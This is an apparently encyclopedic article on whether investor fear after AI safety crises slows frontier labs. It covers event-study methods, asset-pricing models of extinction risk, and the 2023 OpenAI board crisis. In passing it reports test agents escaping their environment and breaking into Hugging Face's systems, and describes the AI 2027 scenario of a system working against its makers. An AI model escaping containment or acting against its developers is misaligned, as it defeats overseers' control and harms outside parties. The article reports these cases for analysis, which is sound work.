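# Investor and market reactions to AI safety crises and capability shocks

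## The investor-fear hypothesis and how market reactions are measured

Few companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can pay out of revenue for the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run new models. They rely on investors, who therefore have some say, at least in principle, over how fast the work goes. Some people hope that if AI proves dangerous, investors will become afraid and pull back, and developers will have to slow down.

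The investor-fear hypothesis is the claim that news of AI danger makes investors withdraw money or apply pressure, and that this slows AI developers down. These developers are mostly frontier labs, the companies with the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The hypothesis has been tested several times since November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had broken into other companies' systems, the heads of the leading labs had called for a slower pace, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

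### A chain of four steps

Spelled out, the hypothesis is a chain:

1. Danger becomes public: people outside the lab learn that an AI system has caused harm, escaped control or could do so.
2. Investors expect to lose money because of it.
3. They sell, withhold new money or press the lab's managers to change course.
4. The lab slows down.

Each step can fail while the others hold, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single step. If each step had a hypothetical 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time.

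Publicity is the step that labs control most. A lab that finds a fault in an unreleased model can keep the finding secret, which prevents traders from reacting to it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. If the agents had not harmed anyone outside OpenAI, the public might have learned of the escape much later or not at all.

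Investors who hear of a danger may not expect to lose money from it. In September 2026, the week insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity, Axios asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, and he answered "No" (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). The article also makes a case that such warnings help sales, because if the models are that powerful, companies and governments must buy AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried far more about operational and security failures, and cited CrowdStrike, a security firm that lost a good part of its market value after it released a faulty software update. The article relies on a handful of interviews rather than a survey, and another investor, Paul Kedrosky, told Axios that opinion was "all over the map."

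Danger can become a financial loss in ordinary ways. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and damage to the trust of business customers. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, adds the government's power to shut the company down. These losses depend on how courts, regulators and customers respond to a danger, so they need not be proportional to it. A modest failure with an identifiable victim may well cost shareholders more than a credible warning of extinction. Morningstar also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay products, which gives them reason to worry about precautions as well as accidents.

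An investor who expects a loss needs a way to act on that expectation. Nobody can buy insurance that pays out after the end of civilisation, and a shareholder in a private company may not find a buyer. Even selling on an open market only transfers the shares to someone less worried.

A frightened investor may press a lab for caution while another offers it money for speed, and a lab that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if all held back but each has reason to go on. Governments can add to the pressure to continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, replied to safety warnings in September 2026 by saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese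 won't pause."

A lab may also slow down for reasons unrelated to its investors. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, and presents this as a choice of safety over growth. A slowdown therefore supports the hypothesis only if investors had asked for it or the lab had reason to think they would.

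### Partial versions, and the opposite claim

Nobody seems to have stated all four steps in print. The chain is a reconstruction from arguments that each contain part of it.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, comes closest to the investor-fear hypothesis, though he dislikes the idea. According to Gizmodo, he complained that talk of the end of the world was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. His complaint links publicity to withheld money but goes no further. Gizmodo's writer replied that AI companies use large-scale risks as marketing, since a product that could endanger society must be powerful. By September 2026 Huang was making a similar charge. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that AI fears serve to generate cybersecurity business. This fits awkwardly with his other complaint, though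 fear could deter some investors while also selling security software. Huang is an interested party, since Nvidia profits from AI spending.

Writers on AI risk have mostly put their hopes in voters and officials. Many discuss "warning shots", accidents serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that recovery is impossible. A 2022 forum post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, responds to sceptics who point out that COVID killed millions of people and that governments have gone back to ignoring pandemics. The post largely accepts the sceptics' picture of the US government, media and politics, but cites another historical example and still expects a major disaster caused by a lab to curtail AI research. The investor-fear hypothesis ends in the same outcome, but the post and the sceptics disagree about the effect of public opinion, not of investors.

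The same is true of the best-known takeover scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, the newest system at a leading lab named OpenBrain is working against its makers, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks an internal memo about it to the *New York Times*. A public backlash follows, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee the company, but no investor sells in response. Three months earlier, OpenBrain announces that it has built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work), and investors "shovel billions" into startups that build on such models, even though outside testers have just found the released model alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. In August officials point to the booming stock market to calm the public. A scenario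 is not evidence of what investors would do, but this one was written by people who worry a great deal about AI takeover, and they did not depict investors slowing AI development.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind that scenario, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would force labs to disclose more while deliberately slowing research. Disclosure supports the slowdown, and the plan does not rely on frightened shareholders.

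Others expect disclosure to speed up AI development. *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. The labs might respond that they must now hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have seen through the terrorist's trick. The essay allows that this may be too cynical. Alarming predictions have attracted investment at least once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, published a widely read manifesto on the coming of superintelligence and used it to launch a hedge fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). *Přibrzdit, nebo vydělat?*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reverses the hypothesis, suggesting that investors' expectations, the money already invested in data centres and the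 planned share listings of OpenAI and Anthropic may make it hard for the labs to slow down.

Whether investors push AI labs toward or away from caution might depend on the labs' customers. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* considers both possibilities: investors might shun a cautious lab because they think it wastes their money, or they might favor one because business customers prefer a supplier that won't leak their data. The second possibility is real but narrow, because a model can keep a client's data safe and still be dangerous in the ways that worry people concerned about extinction.

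### Danger news, capability news and slowdown news

A test of the hypothesis has to separate danger news, capability news and slowdown news, which tend to arrive together. Danger news is news that an AI system has caused harm or escaped control, or could do either. Capability news is news that an AI system can do more, or do the same more cheaply, than investors expected. The usual example is the release of a strong model, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses the release dates of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to mark capability news. Slowdown news is news that development will pause, be delayed or slow down, by choice or by law.

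Share prices can fall on news of a capable new model, a slowdown in AI development, or disappointing progress. In January 2025 chip shares fell heavily after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, though no accident had occurred. If labs develop models more slowly, they may buy less equipment, and Hindustan Times' *AI stocks at risk?* lists the chip and memory makers Nvidia, AMD and Micron among the companies that would then lose orders. Futurism's *Racing to a Red Light* describes a concern that investors will be frightened if progress stalls, which is nearly the opposite of being frightened by what AI can do.

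A single headline often reports both a safety failure and an advance in capability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped control, but they had also shown their skill by finding a previously unknown software vulnerability. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, he also warned that agents might be able to take over parts of the internet within six to twelve months. Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets* adds that Anthropic had just published a report on misuse of its models, and that one of its researchers had resigned with a public warning. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* attributes the fall in technology shares on the following Monday to the calls for caution, but all of this news could in principle have contributed.

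Which shares fall can help show what investors are reacting to. An accident at one lab should hurt that lab and its backers most, and might even help a competitor. News of a general slowdown should hurt the firms that sell equipment across the industry. The two are harder to tell apart when headlines mix both kinds of news, but a fall confined to chip makers is poor evidence that investors fear AI itself.

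### Who can sell, and who can press

For nearly all of the period since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed on a stock exchange. They were priced only when they raised money or arranged a share sale, which could be months apart. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but is one part of a very large business. Public investors had to react through other companies' shares. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, also holds a stake in OpenAI.

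The other stand-ins are compute suppliers, which sell the chips, memory, data centres and power that AI runs on. The Information reports that its own story about trouble at OpenAI pushed down the share prices of Oracle and CoreWeave, which had both bet heavily on OpenAI's growth.

The share prices of listed companies used as stand-ins for AI labs give a weak and sometimes distorted signal. If a stake in a lab makes up 5% of a listed company's value and the lab loses a fifth of its worth, the company's shares should fall by 1%, which is an ordinary day's movement. Shares in compute suppliers respond strongly, but to expected spending. Taboga also looks at futures on Anthropic and OpenAI that trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, and cautions that thin trading may make their prices less informative.

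Private investors, on the other hand, have levers that the owner of a few Microsoft shares lacks:

- Funding: they can decline to join the next round, or attach conditions to it.
- Computing credits: a cloud company that pays for its stake partly in prepaid computing can delay or withhold it.
- Board seats: an investor with a director on the board has a vote on who runs the company.
- Tender offers: investors who back out of such an offer, an organised sale in which employees and early holders sell shares at a set price, deprive the staff of cash they were counting on.

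It is unclear whether investors would use these levers to slow a lab. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists investments in Anthropic that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in November 2025, of up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion respectively, along with a $30 billion commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An investor that also sells computing to a lab loses orders when the lab slows down.

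Public shareholders can sell their shares and vote, but their votes may have little effect. Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion* reports that Anthropic's seven founders would keep 50.1% of the voting power after the listing.

### The event study

Shares rise and fall every day, so a fall after bad news proves nothing until one knows how the share would have moved anyway. Economists estimate this with an event study. The usual version, as set out in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), computes an abnormal return:

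AR = R − (α + βRm)

R is the share's return on the day, and Rm is the return of the whole market. β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market, and α is its average return on days when the market does not move. The expression in brackets is the return expected without the news. For example, if a share has β = 1.5 and α = 0, and it falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, its expected return was 1.5 × (−1%) = −1.5%, so its abnormal return is −6% − (−1.5%) = −4.5%.

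Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier stretch of trading. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of shares that gained eligibility for certain investors, uses the period from 250 to 30 days before the event to keep early rumours from affecting the estimate. Whether −4.5% is large depends on the share. A fall of at least that size happens on roughly one day in fifteen if the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 3%, but would be unusual if the standard deviation were 1%.

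The formula works well for an accident at one company but badly for news that moves the whole AI industry, because AI stocks make up so much of the market used as the benchmark. Axios puts the AI-linked part of the US stock market at roughly 40%. Suppose news about AI takes 5% off all those stocks and leaves the rest unchanged. The market then falls 2%, so the formula predicts a 3% fall for an AI stock with β = 1.5 and gives an abnormal return of only −2%. It attributes the other three percentage points of the stock's fall to the market, even though the AI news caused them too.

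A researcher must also choose the event window, the days over which to count the reaction. The sum of the abnormal returns within it is the cumulative abnormal return (CAR). If the invented share gains an abnormal 2% on the second day, its CAR is −4.5% over one day and −2.5% over two. The choice of window can decide the result. DeepSeek released its model on 20 January 2025, but by Taboga's account prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, so a one-day window at the release would have missed nearly all of the reaction. Taboga acknowledges that the exact boundaries of such windows are somewhat arbitrary.

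A longer window lets in more confounding news, meaning other news that could also have moved the price. When the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, companies were reporting earnings, chip shares were already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran was flaring up again. Taboga therefore does not treat the share-price falls of those days even as an upper limit on the release's effect, since good news may have offset part of it. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) notes the general limitation that an abnormal return does not establish that the event caused it. Averaging over many events helps if the other news differs from one event to the next, but there have been few AI disasters so far.

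Even a cleanly measured abnormal return reflects only a change in investors' opinion about price. The company loses no cash, because another investor buys each share that is sold. Heavy trading is also a poor sign that investors are fleeing. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which examines an AI capability shock in February 2026, finds that trading rose almost as much in its comparison group as among the vendors of services that AI might replace, while the sharpest price falls were confined to the firms whose revenue was most directly at risk.

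A lower share price hurts a company when it needs to raise new money. After a fall of 4.5%, it must issue about 4.7% more shares to raise the same sum, which is a small problem and hardly a reason to stop training models. A deep and lasting fall would be more serious and could also affect private labs. In Quartz's *From chip shortages to bubble fears*, the investor Mikael Johnsson expects a collapse in public valuations to reduce the valuations of private AI companies and make it harder for their investors to sell their stakes.

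## What theory predicts a share price does when AI looks dangerous

A share is worth the money its owner expects to receive from the company, marked down because that money arrives later and may not arrive at all. In the simplest case the company earns the same expected amount every year for ever, and its value is

V = CF / r

CF is the expected yearly cash flow, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and for bearing risk. A hypothetical company that expects to earn $120 billion a year is worth $1,000 billion at a discount rate of 12%. If investors demanded 12.5% instead, it would be worth $960 billion, even with the same expected earnings. Most of the cash arrives far in the future. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), puts the average wait for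 payments from the stock market at 10 or 20 years.

### Costs to the company and costs to everyone else

Danger reduces a company's expected cash flow only where the company itself pays, through liability, regulation, lost customers or delay. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) gives examples that have already cost companies money, such as fines for discriminatory lending and hiring algorithms, lawsuits over insurance claims that AI systems denied, and data breaches. Harm to people who cannot sue, or cannot prove which system hurt them, costs shareholders nothing unless it drives away customers or leads regulators to act.

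Suppose, again with invented numbers, that news raises the chance of a serious accident at the $1,000 billion company by 2 percentage points. The accident would cost the company $50 billion and the rest of society $2,000 billion. The shareholders' expected loss rises by 2% of $50 billion, so the company's market value should fall by $1 billion, or 0.1%, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. The expected harm to everyone else rises by $40 billion.

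Stricter liability law would narrow this gap but not close it. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would go bankrupt, but under limited liability its shareholders would lose only their shares. Their loss is capped at $1,000 billion, so the company's market value should fall by 2% of that, or $20 billion, even if the accident did ten times as much damage. If a company's shares fall 10% after a report of danger, either investors think ruin has become at least ten percentage points more likely, or they are reacting to something other than the accident's direct cost.

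If all of the invented company's cash flows arrive six months late, its value falls to $1,000 billion / 1.12^0.5, or about $945 billion. That loss of $55 billion (5.5%) is larger than the $50 billion the accident would cost, so a shareholder who cared only about the price would accept an accident that was sure to happen to avoid the delay. The rest of society would prefer the delay. If it cut the chance of the accident by 3 percentage points, it would spare other people $60 billion of expected harm and save the shareholders $1.5 billion.

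Debt makes delay worse for shareholders, because the company must still repay its lenders on the original dates. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. If the invented company also owed $300 billion, the whole business would be worth $1,300 billion. A six-month delay would reduce that by about $72 billion, and shareholders would bear the whole loss, equal to 7.2% of the value of their shares.

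The calculations so far assume that customers wait. They may well wait if every developer pauses at once, but if only one company pauses, its rivals can take its customers. If that company permanently loses a fifth of its cash flow on top of the six-month delay, its value falls by 24%, to about $756 billion, and part of the lost value moves to its rivals. A shareholder might therefore tolerate an industry-wide pause but fight one that binds only the company whose shares she owns. An investor with shares in every developer would worry less about which one won the customers, but she would still lose from the delay.

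### Careful and careless companies

The arithmetic above leaves the discount rate alone. Ceccarelli and Wang build a model in which danger changes both parts of the valuation formula. Each company has two characteristics, which run from 0 to 1: z is how heavily it uses AI, and s is how well it manages the resulting risks to privacy, product safety and staff. In a year without an accident it earns π₀(1 + φz), so AI raises profit. The chance of an accident is

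p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)²

Here p₀ is a background risk that every company faces, and η sets how much AI use adds to it. Because the model squares 1 − s, better management reduces risk most at the most careless companies. At a perfectly managed company (s = 1), AI adds no risk, however much the company uses.

If an accident happens, the company loses on average L = ξ₀ + ν(1 − s), so poor management also makes accidents more expensive. Investors then demand a tail-risk premium, an extra return for exposure to rare, large losses, equal to λ = μpL². The square means that a single large loss weighs more heavily than several small ones with the same total. Value is expected cash flow divided by the higher discount rate:

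V = (π₀(1 + φz) − pL) / (r + λ)

An invented example shows the size of the two effects. Three companies use AI as heavily as possible and earn $120 billion in a year without an accident, with r at 12%, p₀ at 1% and η at 8%. The average loss is $20 billion at the best-managed company and $60 billion at the worst-managed.

| Management quality (s) | Yearly chance of accident | Average loss | Tail-risk premium | Value |
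|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $20bn | 0.02 points | $997bn |
| 0.5 | 3% | $40bn | 0.24 points | $971bn |
| 0 | 9% | $60bn | 1.62 points | $841bn |

At the worst-managed company, accidents cost an expected $5.4 billion a year, which lowers its value by $45 billion. The premium lowers it by a further $114 billion. If investors do demand such a premium, fear can lower a share price by much more than the expected cost of accidents, which gives the investor-fear hypothesis some theoretical support.

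Whether investors demand this premium is debatable. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little from an accident at one of them, and textbook finance predicts no extra return for a risk that people can spread so easily. Ceccarelli and Wang assume that investors dislike lopsided losses even when only one company suffers them. A premium would be easier to defend if an accident at one AI company also lowered the others' share prices, for example because governments then restricted the whole industry, but their model treats accidents as separate events.

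The model also explains why capability news can lower some share prices and raise others. Ceccarelli and Wang represent the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as news that AI was both more profitable and more dangerous than investors had thought. A company's value then changes by the extra profit it can expect, minus the extra accident losses and the effect of the higher premium, so a careful company may gain while a careless one in the same industry loses. If careless companies' shares fall because expected profits are lower, analysts should cut their earnings forecasts for those companies. If the shares fall because the premium is higher, options that protect against a crash in them should become more expensive.

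Ceccarelli and Wang report share-price movements much like the ones they predict. Their sample excludes technology firms, so their evidence concerns companies that use AI, not the labs that make it. Even in their model, investor pressure may not reduce a company's use of AI, because investors reward better management and the company can respond by improving its controls.

### Why extinction hardly affects relative prices

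An accident that killed everyone would leave no shareholders to receive a payment. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, express this through the stochastic discount factor, the weight investors give today to a dollar received in a particular future situation. The weight is high in a depression, when people badly need the dollar, and zero after extinction. An asset's price is the average of its possible payments, each multiplied by its weight. A higher chance of extinction therefore removes the same proportion of value from every payment due on a given date, whoever owes it.

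Suppose news raises the chance of extinction within the next year by 2 percentage points. Shares in an AI lab, shares in a supermarket chain and long-term government bonds would all lose about 2% of their value compared with goods that people can consume today. An investor who fears the lab would gain nothing by moving her money into the supermarket or the bonds, because she would not be alive to use it if extinction happened. An event study would probably miss the fall, because it subtracts the whole market's movement from that of each share.

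If people survive a disaster, assets go on paying, and safe payments become more valuable because many people are poor. Investors therefore have good reason to sell risky shares and buy government bonds. A severe pandemic that spared most of humanity could lower share prices more, relative to bonds, than extinction would.

### Growth, doom and interest rates

If the prospect of extinction makes every future payment less valuable, it should affect interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected either extinction or extremely fast growth would push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and people who expect to be very rich have little reason to, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

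The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. If consumption per person grows 1% a year, the real rate is 2%, close to what rich countries have seen. If it grows 30%, their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, the real rate is 31%. The risk of extinction works like impatience, so a 3% yearly chance of it would add about 3 percentage points. Chow and colleagues find that countries where forecasters expect faster growth tend to have higher real rates. They rely on studies of individuals for the link between death and saving, such as one in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They found little research on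 dangers to a whole population.

Chow and colleagues give several reasons why share prices are much harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth might enrich their owners. A government might seize a successful lab's profits, or the lab might have promised to give them away. The winner might be a private company whose shares the public cannot buy. Faster growth across the economy might even lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If σ is 0.5, the interest rate rises by two points for every point of extra growth, which lowers share prices by more than the higher profits raise them.

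In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term real rates that either transformative AI was several decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He takes this as evidence against growth of 30% a year any time soon, but concedes that growth of 5% would be hard to detect.

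### Fear as a reason to buy

Investors might also respond to danger by buying shares in the companies that cause it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) imagines a sudden advance in AI that raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less. The dividends of listed AI companies more than triple. AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poorest, much like insurance, so the household will pay extra to own them.

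Markets in this model are incomplete. The household cannot buy everything it would need to protect itself, because founders and early backers keep much of the most valuable AI capital private. If the household could buy that capital too, it could insure itself fully, and most of the extra price on listed AI shares would disappear.

In Chen's model, people who fear losing income to AI have a reason to buy AI shares as insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of the advance, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. Extinction risk weakens the reason to buy AI shares and narrows this difference, because a payout doesn't help investors who have died. If one in five such advances would kill everyone, the figures are 20.5 and 12.0.

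The paper warrants some caution. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and had AI agents write the rest. The ratios depend on numbers chosen for illustration, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how strong it is. The paper also claims that households unable to insure themselves may want to block AI even when it would make society richer overall. That would matter a good deal for the investor-fear hypothesis, but Chen admits in the preface that this result is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. He also says consumption after extinction should have been left undefined instead of set at zero.

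### Objections to reading prices as forecasts

Economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes a dispute among US central bankers. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects AI to raise the economy's normal real rate because companies will borrow to invest and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue that AI lowers costs and inflation, which implies a lower normal rate.

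Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues that households will compete to build up wealth before AI replaces labour, because the wealthy will control more of the AI, and that this competition raises interest rates. But Blockworks reports that in a later paper by Maresca, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around major model releases. They explain that rates could fall while growth rises if AI enriches the owners of risky shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. They also suggest that the gains may go to wealthy households, which save much of what they receive, or that faster growth may make government debt safer.

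Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, and they will keep saving. Even then, the prospect of extinction would raise rates.

Even if Chow and colleagues are right about the direction, an observer cannot tell from a high interest rate whether investors expect to get rich or to die. Fear of a disaster that people survive lowers rates, so it could mask either expectation. Even an alarming extinction risk of 0.1% a year would be hard to detect, because it would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, many estimates of the normal real rate have risen by roughly a full point since 2020,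 for reasons that are still unclear.

Chow and colleagues argue that financial traders would correct a mistaken price even if ordinary savers were short-sighted, so long as the traders themselves looked ahead. But a trader who sells long-term bonds because she expects extinction profits only if other people become alarmed while she still has time to spend the money. If they never do, she loses money until the end. Savers who foresee the danger may not spend more either, since it is sensible to plan in case they survive.

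Markets have trouble pricing unlikely disasters, even ones that winning bettors would survive to collect on. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) discusses betting markets on nuclear war and notes that when a price is near 5%, an opponent must stake $19 to offset each dollar staked by someone trying to distort it. The opponent could have earned about 5% a year on that money with almost no risk, so an error of a few percentage points may not be worth correcting. The paper also considers shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, which traded at about 13 times yearly profits in May 2023, and concludes that this price rules out only an invasion of Taiwan that is both soon and very likely. A high share price for an AI company is similarly weak evidence against a catastrophe that is distant or improbable.

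### Predictions for the three kinds of news

The predictions below are for surprises, because investors react only to what they did not already expect. An announced pause may leave prices unchanged if rumours have already lowered them. An accident matters to compute suppliers if it leads to a pause, and a new model can either increase orders or show that developers need fewer chips. The last row gives interest rates, which move in the opposite direction to bond prices.

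| Asset | Danger news: accident at one lab | Danger news: credible warning of extinction | Capability news | Slowdown news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the lab or its listed backers | Fall by the costs the company expects to bear, plus any tail-risk premium | Fall about as much as other shares | Rise if the lab made the advance | Fall, and fall furthest if the lab slows down alone |
| Shares in rival labs | Rise if customers switch; fall if regulators restrict everyone | Fall about as much as other shares | Fall if the advance threatens their products | Fall if all labs slow down; rise if only a competitor does |
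| Shares in compute suppliers | Little change unless investors expect a slowdown | Fall about as much as other shares | Rise if labs need more equipment; fall if they need less | Fall |
| Shares in companies whose work AI could replace | Little change | Fall about as much as other shares | Fall | Rise |
| Long-term real interest rates | Little change | Rise | Rise according to Chow and colleagues; fall on rival accounts | Move the opposite way from capability news |

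## How investors and employees reversed the OpenAI board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he was on his way back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. Investors had pressed hard for his return. This is the clearest case so far of investors using their power over a frontier lab, and they did not use it to slow the lab down. But the board had not warned them of any danger, so the case is limited evidence about the investor-fear hypothesis.

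### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit to accept investment (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. The company's mission, set out in the OpenAI Charter, was to build safe AI that benefits everyone. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came before their financial interests, even if they lost their entire stake. This warning appeared at the start of the paperwork.

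The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with investors' interests. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but, as The Fletcher School notes, had no board seat. Investors could not vote the directors out, and they would have struggled to sue them because usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can enforce the directors' duties in court, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Altman owned no equity. He often pointed out that the board could fire him, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023).

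In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his sworn answers to lawyers in October 2025. He waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left. He and the three outside directors then had four of the six votes.

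### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday at noon in California, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were firing him. Minutes later they told Brockman that he would lose his board seat but keep his job. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Engadget's *What is going on with OpenAI and Sam Altman?* reports that Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI. Brockman resigned that evening, and two senior research leaders followed him.

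Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was leading a tender offer for employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. OpenAI's share price had tripled since the start of the year, so many employees expected a large payout. On Saturday, The Information reported that the sale was in jeopardy and that the price would probably be lower if it went ahead. Altman announced that he would start a new company with Brockman, and OpenAI's investors began to press the board to take both men back.

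The board also considered a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever said in his deposition that Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, and that he joined a call about the plan with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic. He was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. OpenAI had told its investors in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if the investors got nothing.

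By Sunday Microsoft, Thrive, the investment firm Tiger Global and others were working to reinstate Altman, and Mollman reports that they also wanted to replace the board. They were already reviewing possible directors, including Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce. Altman, who spent the day at OpenAI's offices, told investors that he would want a new board and governance structure if he returned. Murati reportedly planned to rehire him and Brockman to force the directors to act. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. A few hours before the stock market opened on Monday, Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group at Microsoft. Microsoft also offered jobs to any other OpenAI employees who wanted to leave.

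On Monday the employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 500 had signed by the morning, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft celebrates OpenAI's return to stability*. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) reports that, as she understood it, one of the venture firms helped draft the letter.

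The venture firms were in a worse position than Microsoft. They might have funded a new company led by Altman, but they could not buy a share of a research group inside Microsoft, and their existing stakes in OpenAI might become worthless. Beltran (2023) reports in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* that some of them were considering suing the directors. Microsoft could gain whether or not Altman returned, though it too could lose part of its investment if OpenAI collapsed.

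On Tuesday D'Angelo negotiated with Altman and some of the investors. Late that evening, already Wednesday 22 November on the US East Coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Taylor would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

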